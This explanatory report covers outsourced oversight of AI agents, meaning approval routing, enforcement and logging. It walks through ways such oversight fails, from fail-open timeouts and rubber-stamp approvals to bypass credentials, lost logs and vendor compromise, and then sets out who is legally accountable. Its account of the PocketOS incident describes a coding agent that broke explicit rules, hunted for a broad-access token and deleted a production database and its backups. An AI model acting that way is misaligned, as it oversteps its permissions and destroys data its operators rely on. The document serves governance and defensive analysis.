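# Who is accountable when oversight of AI agents is bought as a service

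## What does a company buy when it buys oversight of its AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as paying an invoice or changing a database, as well as producing text. Organisations that use agents, called deployers, increasingly pay outside firms, called oversight vendors, to keep a check on those agents. The service usually has three parts. Approval routing holds an action the agent has proposed and sends it to a person or system entitled to allow or refuse it. Enforcement lets the action through or stops it. Logging records what happened.

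When a company buys oversight of its AI agents, one firm does the work and another has to answer for it. Banks that outsource their computing and shops that leave card payments to a processor already face this difficulty.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from four British regulators who work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), distinguishes agents from assistants in borderline cases. An assistant that searches the web is still an assistant, whereas an agent uses what it finds inside a loop of planning and acting, for instance to make a payment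 on the user's behalf.

IMDA divides an agent into a language model, written instructions, memory, planning, tools, and protocols that connect the model to those tools. In May 2026 it added controls and logging, which are what oversight vendors sell. How much control a deployer needs depends on how closely people are meant to be involved. At one end of IMDA's scale, a person approves every action. At the other, the agent works alone and someone may audit it afterwards. In one arrangement in between, the agent works alone except at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

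A hypothetical retailer with this arrangement uses an agent to pay suppliers. Any payment above $10,000 needs human approval, and the retailer pays a vendor $60,000 a year to route these payments for approval, block any that aren't approved and keep the logs.

### One payment, step by step

A payment starts as a proposal. The agent reads a supplier's invoice, and the model produces a request to use the payment tool, choosing the amount and the account number. No money has moved yet. The retailer wrote the agent's instructions and gave it access to the tool. The agent platform, the product on which the agent runs, carries the request.

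The request then reaches the enforcement point, where the software allows or stops the action according to the rules. The sample rules in Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for developers, let an agent search documents freely, forbid it from deleting a database, and require human approval for transfers of funds and outgoing email. The sample's default setting allows any action the rules don't mention, such as writing a file. The sample also requires approval for every transfer, whatever its size. The retailer's rule depends on the amount as well, so the retailer must choose a threshold and decide whether several payments of $9,000 to one account count as one. The deployer writes the rule, and the vendor runs the software that applies it without a person making any decision at this step.

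Suppose the invoice is for $40,000. The software holds the payment. Microsoft's version creates a ticket with the agent's identity, the proposed action and the reason, marks the ticket as pending and suspends the agent. The request must then reach an approver. HumanLayer, a San Francisco start-up that sold an early product of this kind, delivered such requests through Slack, text message or email. Its servers handled finding the right person and collecting the answer, but only the customer can decide who that person is.

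Who keeps the agent waiting in the meantime is less obvious than it sounds. HumanLayer's documentation offers several ways to connect the product, and the division of work changes with each:

- With a "decorator", a short marker above a function in the customer's code, HumanLayer's library creates the request, halts the function, and then runs it or returns the refusal to the model.
- With "fetch approval", the library still halts the agent, but the customer's own code must act on the answer.
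- With "creating and fetching", the customer's code does the waiting too, usually in a loop that keeps checking for an answer. The library only creates the request and fetches its status.

All of these are the same product from the same vendor. A finance director who believes the vendor blocks unapproved payments may be wrong if the retailer's engineers chose to write the waiting loop themselves.

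Next, someone decides whether to approve the action. For the retailer, this is a manager on its own staff. If nobody answers, a setting determines what happens. In Microsoft's tutorial, the request expires after 300 seconds and the software refuses the action. This control fails closed, meaning that the action stops if the control breaks or gets no answer. If the customer switches the setting to "allow", the control fails open and the action goes ahead. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to building approvals on its agent platform, includes a sample for expense claims that waits seven days. Another sample adds a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24. If an agent proposes a payment at two in the morning, a five-minute limit almost certainly means refusal, while a seven-day limit gives the manager time to answer but could leave the supplier waiting for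 payment. The deployer chooses the setting or keeps the one in the sample.

A decision to approve or refuse a payment has no effect until the software's enforcement point releases the payment or returns the refusal to the agent. Cloudflare's tool for agents that write their own code records the exact call and its details before pausing, then runs that call once a person approves it. This matters for payments because approving $40,000 to one account gives little protection if the account number can still change.

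The last component is the log, which in Microsoft's example records that the finance agent requested a transfer, the software escalated the request and a named manager approved it. In Cloudflare's sample, the customer's developer creates the log as a table with columns for the decision, the person, the time and the reason. The decision column accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so the table doesn't record a request that expires unless the developer provides for it.

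On this path the retailer writes the rules, names the approvers and makes the decision. Its $60,000 buys the machinery in between.

### The forms on sale

A routing tool leaves the deployer with the most work, because the software passes questions to the customer's own staff, who must answer them all. HumanLayer began as a routing tool. Its founder, Dexter Horthy, had been building an agent that could delete database tables nobody had queried for 90 days. He did not want it to run unsupervised, so he added approval steps that later became the product. HumanLayer promised in its launch post that "human review guarantees nothing bad can happen", but no approval step can guarantee that, because a reviewer can approve a bad payment.

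The company has since changed its product. *HumanLayer*, a profile of the firm by its investor Y Combinator, now describes a coding tool and a team of three. The firm reported a little over $3 million in total funding as of August 2026, according to AI Engineer's conference page *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (2026). A vendor of that size would struggle to pay a $1 million claim.

A vendor can also supply the reviewers, and it then makes the decisions as well as providing the oversight system. The quality of those decisions depends on what outside reviewers can see. A vendor's reviewer can compare an account number with the retailer's supplier file, but can find out whether the goods arrived only if the retailer shares its warehouse records.

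The main argument for having another AI review agents' work is that agents act faster than people can review. Gartner (2025), the research and advisory firm, calls such products "guardian agents" and says they can be used to check what an AI has written, watch what agents do so that someone can follow up, and change or block actions as they happen. Its February 2026 Market Guide sets broader requirements. According to an article in The Hacker News contributed by Orchid Security, which sells products in this market, the mandatory features include a traceable view of each agent's actions, continuing evaluation of whether agents remain secure and compliant, and inspection and enforcement while the agent runs.

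The retailer does not need any of this to compare an amount with its $10,000 threshold, which takes only arithmetic. A guardian agent would be more useful for judging whether an invoice resembles the supplier's earlier ones. The vendor's software would then make that decision, within goals set by the retailer. Gartner also wants companies to monitor and log the guardians themselves, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026).

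Some deployers buy no separate product because their agent platform already includes controls. Cloudflare's guide groups its own controls by who makes the agent pause, which can be the developer of an outside tool the agent uses, of the application, or of an agent that writes code. AgilePoint, a platform vendor that distributes Gartner's guide, reports that Gartner puts AgilePoint in the same category as Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Databricks and Salesforce. These built-in controls are easy to switch on, but they usually govern only the agents on their own platform.

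A company with agents on several platforms can instead put a separate layer across all of them. This is often a gateway that every agent's requests must pass through. According to Clawvisor, which sells a gateway and competes with HumanLayer, developers using HumanLayer have to mark each risky function for approval, whereas its own gateway checks every use of a tool and also keeps the credentials. The Orchid article in The Hacker News notes that a gateway works only on traffic that goes through it, and teams can go around it. Gartner nevertheless expects large companies to need a layer that is independent of the platforms, partly because no platform can police agents that run outside it.

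The size of the market depends on what one counts. Gartner (2026) puts spending on securing AI of all kinds at $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. Governance platforms and gateways, the two named categories closest to oversight of agents, make up $526 million of the 2026 figure. Gartner estimates, according to IT Brew, that less than 1% of company spending on agentic AI goes to guardian agents, and it expects that share to reach 5–7% by 2028.

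The longer forecasts are less reliable. In June 2025 Gartner expected guardian agents to reach at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. An unofficial online summary of the February 2026 guide, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, gives at least 6% for the same year, or more than $3 billion. That sum looks like 6% of another research firm's $52.6 billion forecast for AI agents as a whole, which would make it depend on both forecasts. Gartner's description of the present is probably more reliable. The Hacker News quotes it as saying that deployments in early 2026 were "mainly prototypes or pilots". Gartner also expects larger security companies to buy start-ups in the field, so the retailer's vendor could have a new owner before the contract ends.

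### Who is involved, and in what sense they are responsible

Even a simple purchase of oversight brings in a fair number of parties:

- the model developer, which trains the language model inside the agent;
- the provider of the agent platform, which may offer oversight tools of its own;
- the deployer, here the retailer;
- the oversight vendor;
- the vendor's subcontractors, such as the cloud company that stores its logs or the messaging service that carries its approval requests;
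- the assessor, an outside firm that examines the vendor's controls and may issue an attestation, a formal statement that they were in place;
- the regulator, which can demand an explanation from the firms it supervises and may be able to penalise them;
- the injured third party, someone who suffers a loss without having bought or sold any of this, such as a supplier whose invoice stays unpaid.

One company can hold several of these positions. Cloudflare hosts agents and also supplies the tools for approving what they do. Other products split a position in two. IMDA's May 2026 version was the first to list platform providers separately from the firms that build systems and applications.

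People who call one of these parties "responsible" may mean task responsibility, accountability or liability. Task responsibility is the duty to carry out a given piece of work, and a deployer can hand it to someone else. Suppose the vendor, whose job is to keep the retailer's payment logs, deletes a year of them by mistake. A regulator that wants to see the logs will still ask the retailer, which cannot refer the regulator to the vendor. The retailer has accountability, the duty to answer to regulators, courts or the public for an outcome. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a loss. If the retailer is fined or spends $50,000 on reconstructing the records, liability may fall on the vendor, the retailer or both, depending on the contract and the law.

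Handing over the task does not by itself transfer the other two. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that Singapore's framework treats deployers as accountable for what their agents do, even when several firms were involved. The DRCF similarly says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law.

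One night the retailer's agent sends $1 million to the wrong account. That is a hundred times the approval threshold and nearly seventeen times the vendor's annual fee. The supplier, which has no contract with the vendor, is still unpaid. The next morning, the retailer knows the payment went out but does not yet know whether the vendor's software failed to hold it or one of the retailer's own managers approved it without checking the account number.

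## How does bought oversight fail, and who could have prevented it?

At least six faults could explain why the retailer's $1 million went to the wrong account. Lawyers and economists use the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that could have avoided a loss for the least money. That party doesn't automatically have to pay, but it is a sensible place to start when deciding who should. The cheapest cost avoider also differs from fault to fault.

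### A. No rule covered the payments

In this version nothing malfunctioned. The agent paid a long invoice line by line, in 112 payments of about $9,000 each. The vendor's software compared each payment with the $10,000 threshold and let it through, because the retailer had never said that payments to the same account should be added together.

The retailer could have prevented this most easily, by adding a daily limit on what the agent may pay to any single account. The vendor could have asked about a limit when it set up the service, but it could not have known what the limit should be, because normal payment patterns differ between businesses. A wholesaler with hundreds of deliveries a day, for example, might normally make 112 payments to one supplier.

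Gaps like this are easy to leave because some products allow everything until the customer restricts them. HiveMQ sells a platform on which companies build agents, with examples mostly from factories. According to its *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent carries out every action immediately, without requesting approval, unless the customer configures it to ask. HiveMQ also advises customers to choose the level of approval by the widest effect an action could have, not its typical effect. The retailer's payment tool could empty its bank account, even if a typical payment is $3,000. Someone who considered that when writing the rules would probably have included a limit on total daily payments.

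### B. Nobody answered, and the payment went ahead

Here the agent proposed a single payment of $1 million, and the software held it. The approval request went to a manager who had left the company in the spring. Five minutes later, with no reply, the software released the money.

Bought oversight can fail without anyone choosing it. HiveMQ's customers can tell an agent to continue, skip the action or cancel it when an approval request expires. If they choose nothing, the agent continues after five minutes, "as if a person approved it". Microsoft's version refuses the action when a request expires. If a retailer switched from Microsoft's version to HiveMQ and kept the default settings, actions that nobody had approved would go ahead instead of being refused.

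A setting's name may not be a reliable guide to what happens when nobody responds, either. HiveMQ says its "controlled" mode, meant for high-impact actions, runs an action only after a person explicitly approves it. But its general timeout settings apply to all modes and default to continuing, and HiveMQ tells customers to set "reject" for controlled actions. It isn't clear from this whether a controlled action would run if the customer kept the default and the request timed out. The retailer should find out by sending a test payment and letting the approval request expire.

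Failing open can be reasonable for some actions. For agents that run overnight, when requests can expire before anyone sees them, HiveMQ suggests a short timeout followed by "continue" as one option, but only for actions that can tolerate running without approval. Adjusting the alert threshold on a factory sensor may qualify, but sending $1 million to a bank account does not.

The vendor could have prevented this version of the failure most easily, if it sells its product for approving payments. It can change a default once for every customer, whereas each customer has to discover the problem separately. The retailer could have prevented it almost as easily. It knew the manager had left, and it needed only a few minutes to name a replacement or change the timeout to "reject". Changing the timeout is the better fix, because it also works when the right manager is assigned but asleep.

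### C. The approver stopped reading

The request reached the right manager, who approved it along with 199 others that day. Even without lunch or other work, an eight-hour day allows only 2.4 minutes per request. If it takes five minutes to check an account number against the supplier file and find the delivery note, 200 requests would take nearly 17 hours. The retailer could have done this calculation before it switched the agent on.

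Errors are also rare, which makes them harder to spot. If one request in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the manager sees about one such request a week, among 999 that deserved approval.

HiveMQ warns that a constant stream of requests can leave less attention for each one, and that oversight adds value only when a person has time to review every request. That is plausible, but it is a vendor's advice and comes without measurements, so the retailer can't learn from it whether a manager's limit is 20 requests a day or 150. The retailer could find out by mixing in test requests with known errors and counting how many the manager catches.

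The obvious remedy is to request approval less often. HiveMQ lets customers require it only under certain conditions, for example when the agent's confidence in its own analysis falls below 0.85. This looks like a poor filter for payments, because the model also produces the confidence figure and may report high confidence even when it has misread an account number. It would make more sense to request approval whenever the account number is new or the amount is far from the supplier's usual one. That rule would have flagged this payment and spared the manager most of the other 199. The drawback is that a mistaken payment would go through with no human check if the account was familiar and the amount looked ordinary.

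The retailer could have prevented this failure most easily, since it chose the threshold and decided how many approvers to employ. The vendor could still have helped with little effort. If its software records when a manager opens and answers each request, the vendor can report that somebody is approving payments every four seconds.

### D. The payment never reached the enforcement point

Before the retailer hired the vendor, an engineer had connected the accounts system to the bank with a credential, a string of characters that works like a password between programs. Nobody cancelled the credential, and the agent used it to send the payment straight to the bank, so the vendor's software could not stop the payment.

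PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database through a similar gap on 24 April 2026. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent hit a problem with its credentials. According to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it then searched local files and found a token with broad access to Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used the token to delete a storage volume through Railway, with no confirmation step. This deleted both the live data and the recent backups within nine seconds.

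The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Railway later said it had recovered the data.

The agent had explicit rules against destructive actions. It broke them, then produced a text listing the ones it had broken. The founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, called this text a confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised some caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot itself, but the deletion happened whether or not that part is accurate. Written instructions influence what an agent tries to do but don't block its actions, and Railway's systems accepted the command because the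 token was valid.

Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", meaning Cursor and Railway. That is at least half right. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, but according to The Verge the company hadn't realised what the token allowed. Railway knew, or could have known, what it allowed. Railway has since added a delay to deletions, which suggests the fix was not very difficult. None of these accounts mentions an outside oversight vendor, and such a vendor would have helped only if the delete command had to pass through its software.

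The retailer could have prevented its loss more easily than anyone else, by listing every credential that could move money and cancelling those that bypassed the vendor. A vendor can ask for such a list, but it cannot see credentials it hasn't been told about. The bank could also have helped, much as Railway did, by holding the first large payment to an unfamiliar account for a day.

### E. The logs are missing

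Missing logs didn't send the money to the wrong account. They leave the retailer unable to show which of the other faults did.

The bank statement helps a little. Version A would appear as 112 payments, and the bank may be able to identify version D from the credential used to send the money. But an expired request, a careless approval and a break-in at the vendor would each appear as one ordinary transfer. The manager may say that no request ever arrived, and nobody can check that without a log.

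Sometimes the records never existed. HiveMQ's customers have to enable the audit trail in the agent's configuration, and it covers only agents that run under what HiveMQ calls an orchestrator. In other cases, recording stops and nobody notices. FutureSearch, a company that runs research agents, routes their requests through a product called LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes a routine LiteLLM update that stopped the company from charging its users for six and a half days. The agents worked normally throughout. The company had plenty of alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that fell to zero, and an engineer noticed the problem by accident. These were billing records, but a log of approvals could stop in the same way, because an agent can pay an invoice without logging the approval.

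Logs can also record sensitive data that they should leave out. On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM reported a fault that could include customers' access keys in plain text in the records of some safety checks. Administrators and others with access to the monitoring systems could read those keys. LiteLLM gave the duration as "unknown".

If the retailer never switched logging on, it was the party that could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost. If the vendor lost the records, that party was the vendor, which could have kept a second copy for a small part of its $60,000 fee. In both cases, the retailer could have limited the damage by comparing the bank's list of payments above $10,000 with the logged approvals every morning. This check takes a few minutes and would reveal missing records within a day.

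### F. Somebody broke into the vendor

In the last version, the retailer's rules were sound and its managers were careful, but an attacker had taken over the vendor's systems. Whoever controls the enforcement point can release a payment and may also be able to alter the log.

LiteLLM went through two such break-ins in 2026. Its product is an AI gateway, software that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models, limits access and spending, and keeps a log. LiteLLM also offers a gateway that controls which tools agents may use. This is close to what an oversight vendor sells. Gateways are attractive targets because they usually hold the keys to many other services. Much of LiteLLM's software is open source, so anyone can install it for free.

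The attack in March began with Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build system used to scan for security weaknesses and that attackers had already compromised. The build system tests and publishes new versions of LiteLLM. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three contributing causes. The build system didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version that the team had checked, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need.

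With those credentials, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded two versions of their own to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an address unaffiliated with the company.

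Accounts differ widely on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, gives 46 minutes and about 47,000 downloads, a count taken from PyPI's public download data (Willison, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

The two download counts work out at roughly 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, so PyPI's larger total mostly reflects its longer period. PyPI's account of that period is the more reliable one, because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself and breaks the time down into 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes before it acted. None of the three sources explains the disagreement. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time the versions had been deleted,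 to check their systems. A customer would be wise to use that wider window.

The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, another AI-written entry, gives a later figure of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but doesn't say who counted them. The pipeline count is over three times PyPI's download count, so it probably includes pipelines that could have fetched the bad versions but didn't.

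Exposure depended largely on how a customer installed the software. The compromised versions did not reach customers who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official packaged image, which fixes the version of every component. They did reach customers who automatically installed the newest version from PyPI, and PyPI estimates that such installations made up 40–50% of the total. Some companies had LiteLLM only because other software included it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions.

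#### What Mercor lost

Mercor, a start-up with a reported valuation of $10 billion, hires contractors to produce training data for AI companies. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, describes it as the first organisation to confirm publicly that it was a victim. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, though The Record put the group's claim at "hundreds of gigabytes". The larger figure fits the breakdown in *Mercor Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld of one complaint against the company: 211 gigabytes of candidate records, about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. But the complaint's figures come from press reports, so they don't independently confirm the hackers' claim. Lapsus$ published samples that, according to Fortune (2026), appeared to include Slack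 data, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

The people in those records had no say in which gateway Mercor used. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports one complaint's estimate that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, with Social Security numbers among the data at issue. By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Some of the claims concern how Mercor monitored its contractors and shared their data, and have little to do with LiteLLM. Mercor disputes the lawsuits. It also lost business, at least for a while, when Meta paused its work with the company, as a Meta spokesman confirmed in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

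In June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation and confirmed that the compromised LiteLLM versions had affected it. The company described LiteLLM as a commonly used open-source tool and said the attack had hit a significant number of companies.

#### Who could have stopped it

LiteLLM could have prevented the March attack with the least effort, by pinning its scanner to a specific version and keeping its publishing credentials away from the scanning step. It had started on both within days of the attack. Its users could also have protected themselves easily with a "cooldown", a setting PyPI recommends that refuses any package released less than, say, three days ago. The malicious versions lasted less than three hours, so a three-day wait would have kept them out. But the wait also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them.

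On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM through its own release system. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. The attackers used a key that LiteLLM had exposed by mistake in May. Staff soon noticed the error and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key.

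An approval step failed here as well. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any engineer could start one and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had stolen access to two engineers' accounts and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. The software followed its settings, but no honest person took part in the decision. The stricter rule might not have saved LiteLLM, since the attacker also had enough access to remove it.

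The advice to use the official packaged image would have protected customers in March but not in October, when that image also had a malicious version. Enterprise customers on LiteLLM's private release were not affected. Waiting three days before installing a new release would have protected customers both times.

The retailer can't count on that defence. If its vendor hosts the software, the vendor decides which version runs and when to update it. The vendor can therefore prevent the break-in most easily, and the retailer can only limit what an intruder could do next. For example, the retailer could ask its bank to refuse transfers above $100,000 a day unless a director confirms them by phone. This check would be a nuisance on days with large invoices, but neither the agent nor the vendor could switch it off.

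## Who answers to regulators and to the people harmed?

The unpaid supplier has the simplest claim. It delivered its goods, the retailer owes it $1 million, and a payment to a stranger's account doesn't normally settle the debt. The supplier can sue the retailer under their contract without knowing which of the six faults occurred or even that an oversight vendor exists.

Someone without a contract has more to prove. Suppose the retailer uses the same vendor to approve the actions of a second agent, which runs the conveyor belts in its warehouse. An approval request expires, the vendor's software releases the action, and the agent restarts a belt that a visiting delivery driver is leaning over, breaking the driver's arm. To win compensation, the driver must usually show that somebody had a duty to prevent the injury, and the retailer and the vendor may each blame the other.

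### Why the deployer comes first

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a business that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. Non-delegable duties are an exception. The business can pay a contractor to carry out such a duty, but it remains liable if the contractor does it badly.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule to car brakes in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A driver hit another car when her brakes failed, about three months after she had paid a mechanic to overhaul them. She had not been careless herself, but the court held her liable because keeping the brakes in order was her duty and the mechanic's mistake put her in breach of it. The court's reasons were partly practical, since a car's owner benefits from using it, chooses the mechanic, and can insist on one with enough money to cover a claim.

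Those reasons fit a company that runs an AI agent fairly well. But courts recognise non-delegable duties only in certain situations, such as dangerous work or the care of vulnerable people. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court found that an education authority owed such a duty to a ten-year-old who suffered brain damage in a swimming lesson run by a contractor. Supervising an AI agent is not one of the established situations. The delivery driver would do better to rely on an older duty that has little to do with AI, such as a business's duty to keep its premises reasonably safe for visitors, which California already treats as non-delegable.

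Regulatory duties usually lead to the same result more directly, because the law names the party that must comply, and that party can't transfer its duty to a vendor.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The ruling is still the best-known early rejection of the defence that the AI was responsible rather than the company using it, but it doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only produced text.

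California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes that excuse. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The retailer therefore couldn't answer the driver's claim by arguing that the agent restarted the belt by itself. It could still argue that the restart didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the vendor was at fault. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or settle how the retailer and the vendor should share the blame.

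### What regulators have said

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has addressed outside suppliers most directly. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. For a retailer with sales of $200 million a year, the maximum fine would be $20 million, more than 300 times the vendor's annual fee.

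The CMA also expects someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's work regularly, and the business to fix problems quickly. An oversight vendor can help with the review, but if its reports show that an agent keeps refusing valid refunds, the retailer has to fix the problem. The guidance covers dealings with customers, so it applies to an agent that handles refunds but not to one that pays suppliers. It is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), although the consumer law behind it is.

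Personal AI agents carry out tasks for individual consumers. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement by four British regulators on 30 October 2026, sets out how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will work together. On 16 November the regulators wrote jointly to ministers about what they expect from firms that release these agents (DRCF, 2026). When Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain eight days later, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer rules apply to Muse as to any other product.

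A company's internal payment agent is a different product, so these statements affect the retailer only indirectly, but they suggest that British regulators intend to start from existing law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has taken the same approach. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that one of the ICO's directors said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has also asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code, so more detailed rules may follow.

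A deployer can be accountable even when nobody knows exactly what went wrong. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF as warning that errors spreading between several agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". This difficulty affects the retailer as well as the injured person, because the retailer has to answer the regulator before it can show that the vendor caused the failure.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared an AI agent to a tool at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that some companies had described AI systems as beyond human control when the audit trails showed the systems following instructions.

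Hennis (2026) concludes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that responsibility lies with whoever gave the instruction, which at a company using an agent is often its own staff. This works well for the retailer whose rules allowed 112 payments of about $9,000, but less well for PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted the database despite instructions not to destroy anything. In that case, it makes more sense to ask who let the agent reach a token that allowed the deletion.

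Ferguson's remarks came from one conference appearance and have no legal force. They seem a weak basis for Zweifel-Keegan's argument that they create a de facto federal standard, under which companies would need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI also treats the deployer as accountable, but it is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

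The FTC can pursue a vendor for its own conduct, though perhaps not for what customers do with its product. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but later set it aside. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know customers would use it to break the law. By that reasoning, a vendor would not commit an offence by selling an approval tool that a retailer then sets up badly. A promise like the one in HumanLayer's launch post is riskier because the vendor makes that claim itself.

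### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight in more detail, but its main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. That category almost certainly includes an agent that rejects job applicants but not one that pays invoices, so suppose the retailer uses an agent to screen job applications for its shops.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Five articles matter most here:

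- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them.
- Article 25 covers the supply chain. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A provider also needs a written agreement with the firms whose tools or components go into its system.
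- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet to the retailer's hiring agent. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Once they apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

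An oversight vendor hired by the deployer has no clear place in this scheme. It didn't develop the hiring agent and doesn't use it to choose staff, so it is normally neither provider nor deployer. The written agreement in Article 25 is between the provider and its suppliers, so it doesn't cover a vendor that the retailer adds later. If the retailer wants the vendor to train its reviewers or report faults within a day, it has to put that in their contract.

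The logging duties have a similar gap, because they cover logs that the high-risk system generates. If a separate product records who approved a rejection, the six-month minimum for keeping logs may not apply to that record, even though a regulator investigating an unfair rejection would probably ask for it first. The retailer might also argue that logs on the vendor's servers were never under its control. That argument would be weak, because the retailer chose to keep them there, and a contractual right to copy the logs would avoid the dispute.

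#### Can a vendor's reviewers do the overseeing?

The wording of Article 26 probably allows a deployer to assign oversight to people outside the company, because it requires "natural persons", meaning human beings, but doesn't require them to be the deployer's employees. A guardian agent doesn't qualify, however good it is.

The harder condition is authority. The vendor's reviewers need the power to stop a rejection, and the retailer has to respect their decision. They have no authority if they can only send comments to a hiring manager who never reads them. The retailer could also undermine their power without changing the contract, by moving to another vendor whenever reviewers overturn too many decisions. Employees face similar pressure, but an outside reviewer is easier to replace.

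Money may limit human review more than the law does. Even if the vendor spent its whole $60,000 fee on reviewers at $40 an hour, it would get 1,500 hours a year, or three minutes for each of the 30,000 applications. That might be enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a required licence, but not to read a CV properly and consider whether the agent was unfair. The retailer could have people review only the doubtful rejections, but it would then have to trust whatever selects them.

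If the reviewers turn out to be untrained or overworked, the retailer is still the party that breached Article 26.

### When can an injured person reach the vendor?

An injured person would usually sue the deployer first, and would turn to the vendor if the deployer had no money or had done nothing wrong. Outsiders generally can't enforce the contract between the two firms, and a liability cap in that contract generally doesn't bind them. A vendor that has capped its liability to the deployer could therefore still owe the injured person the full amount.

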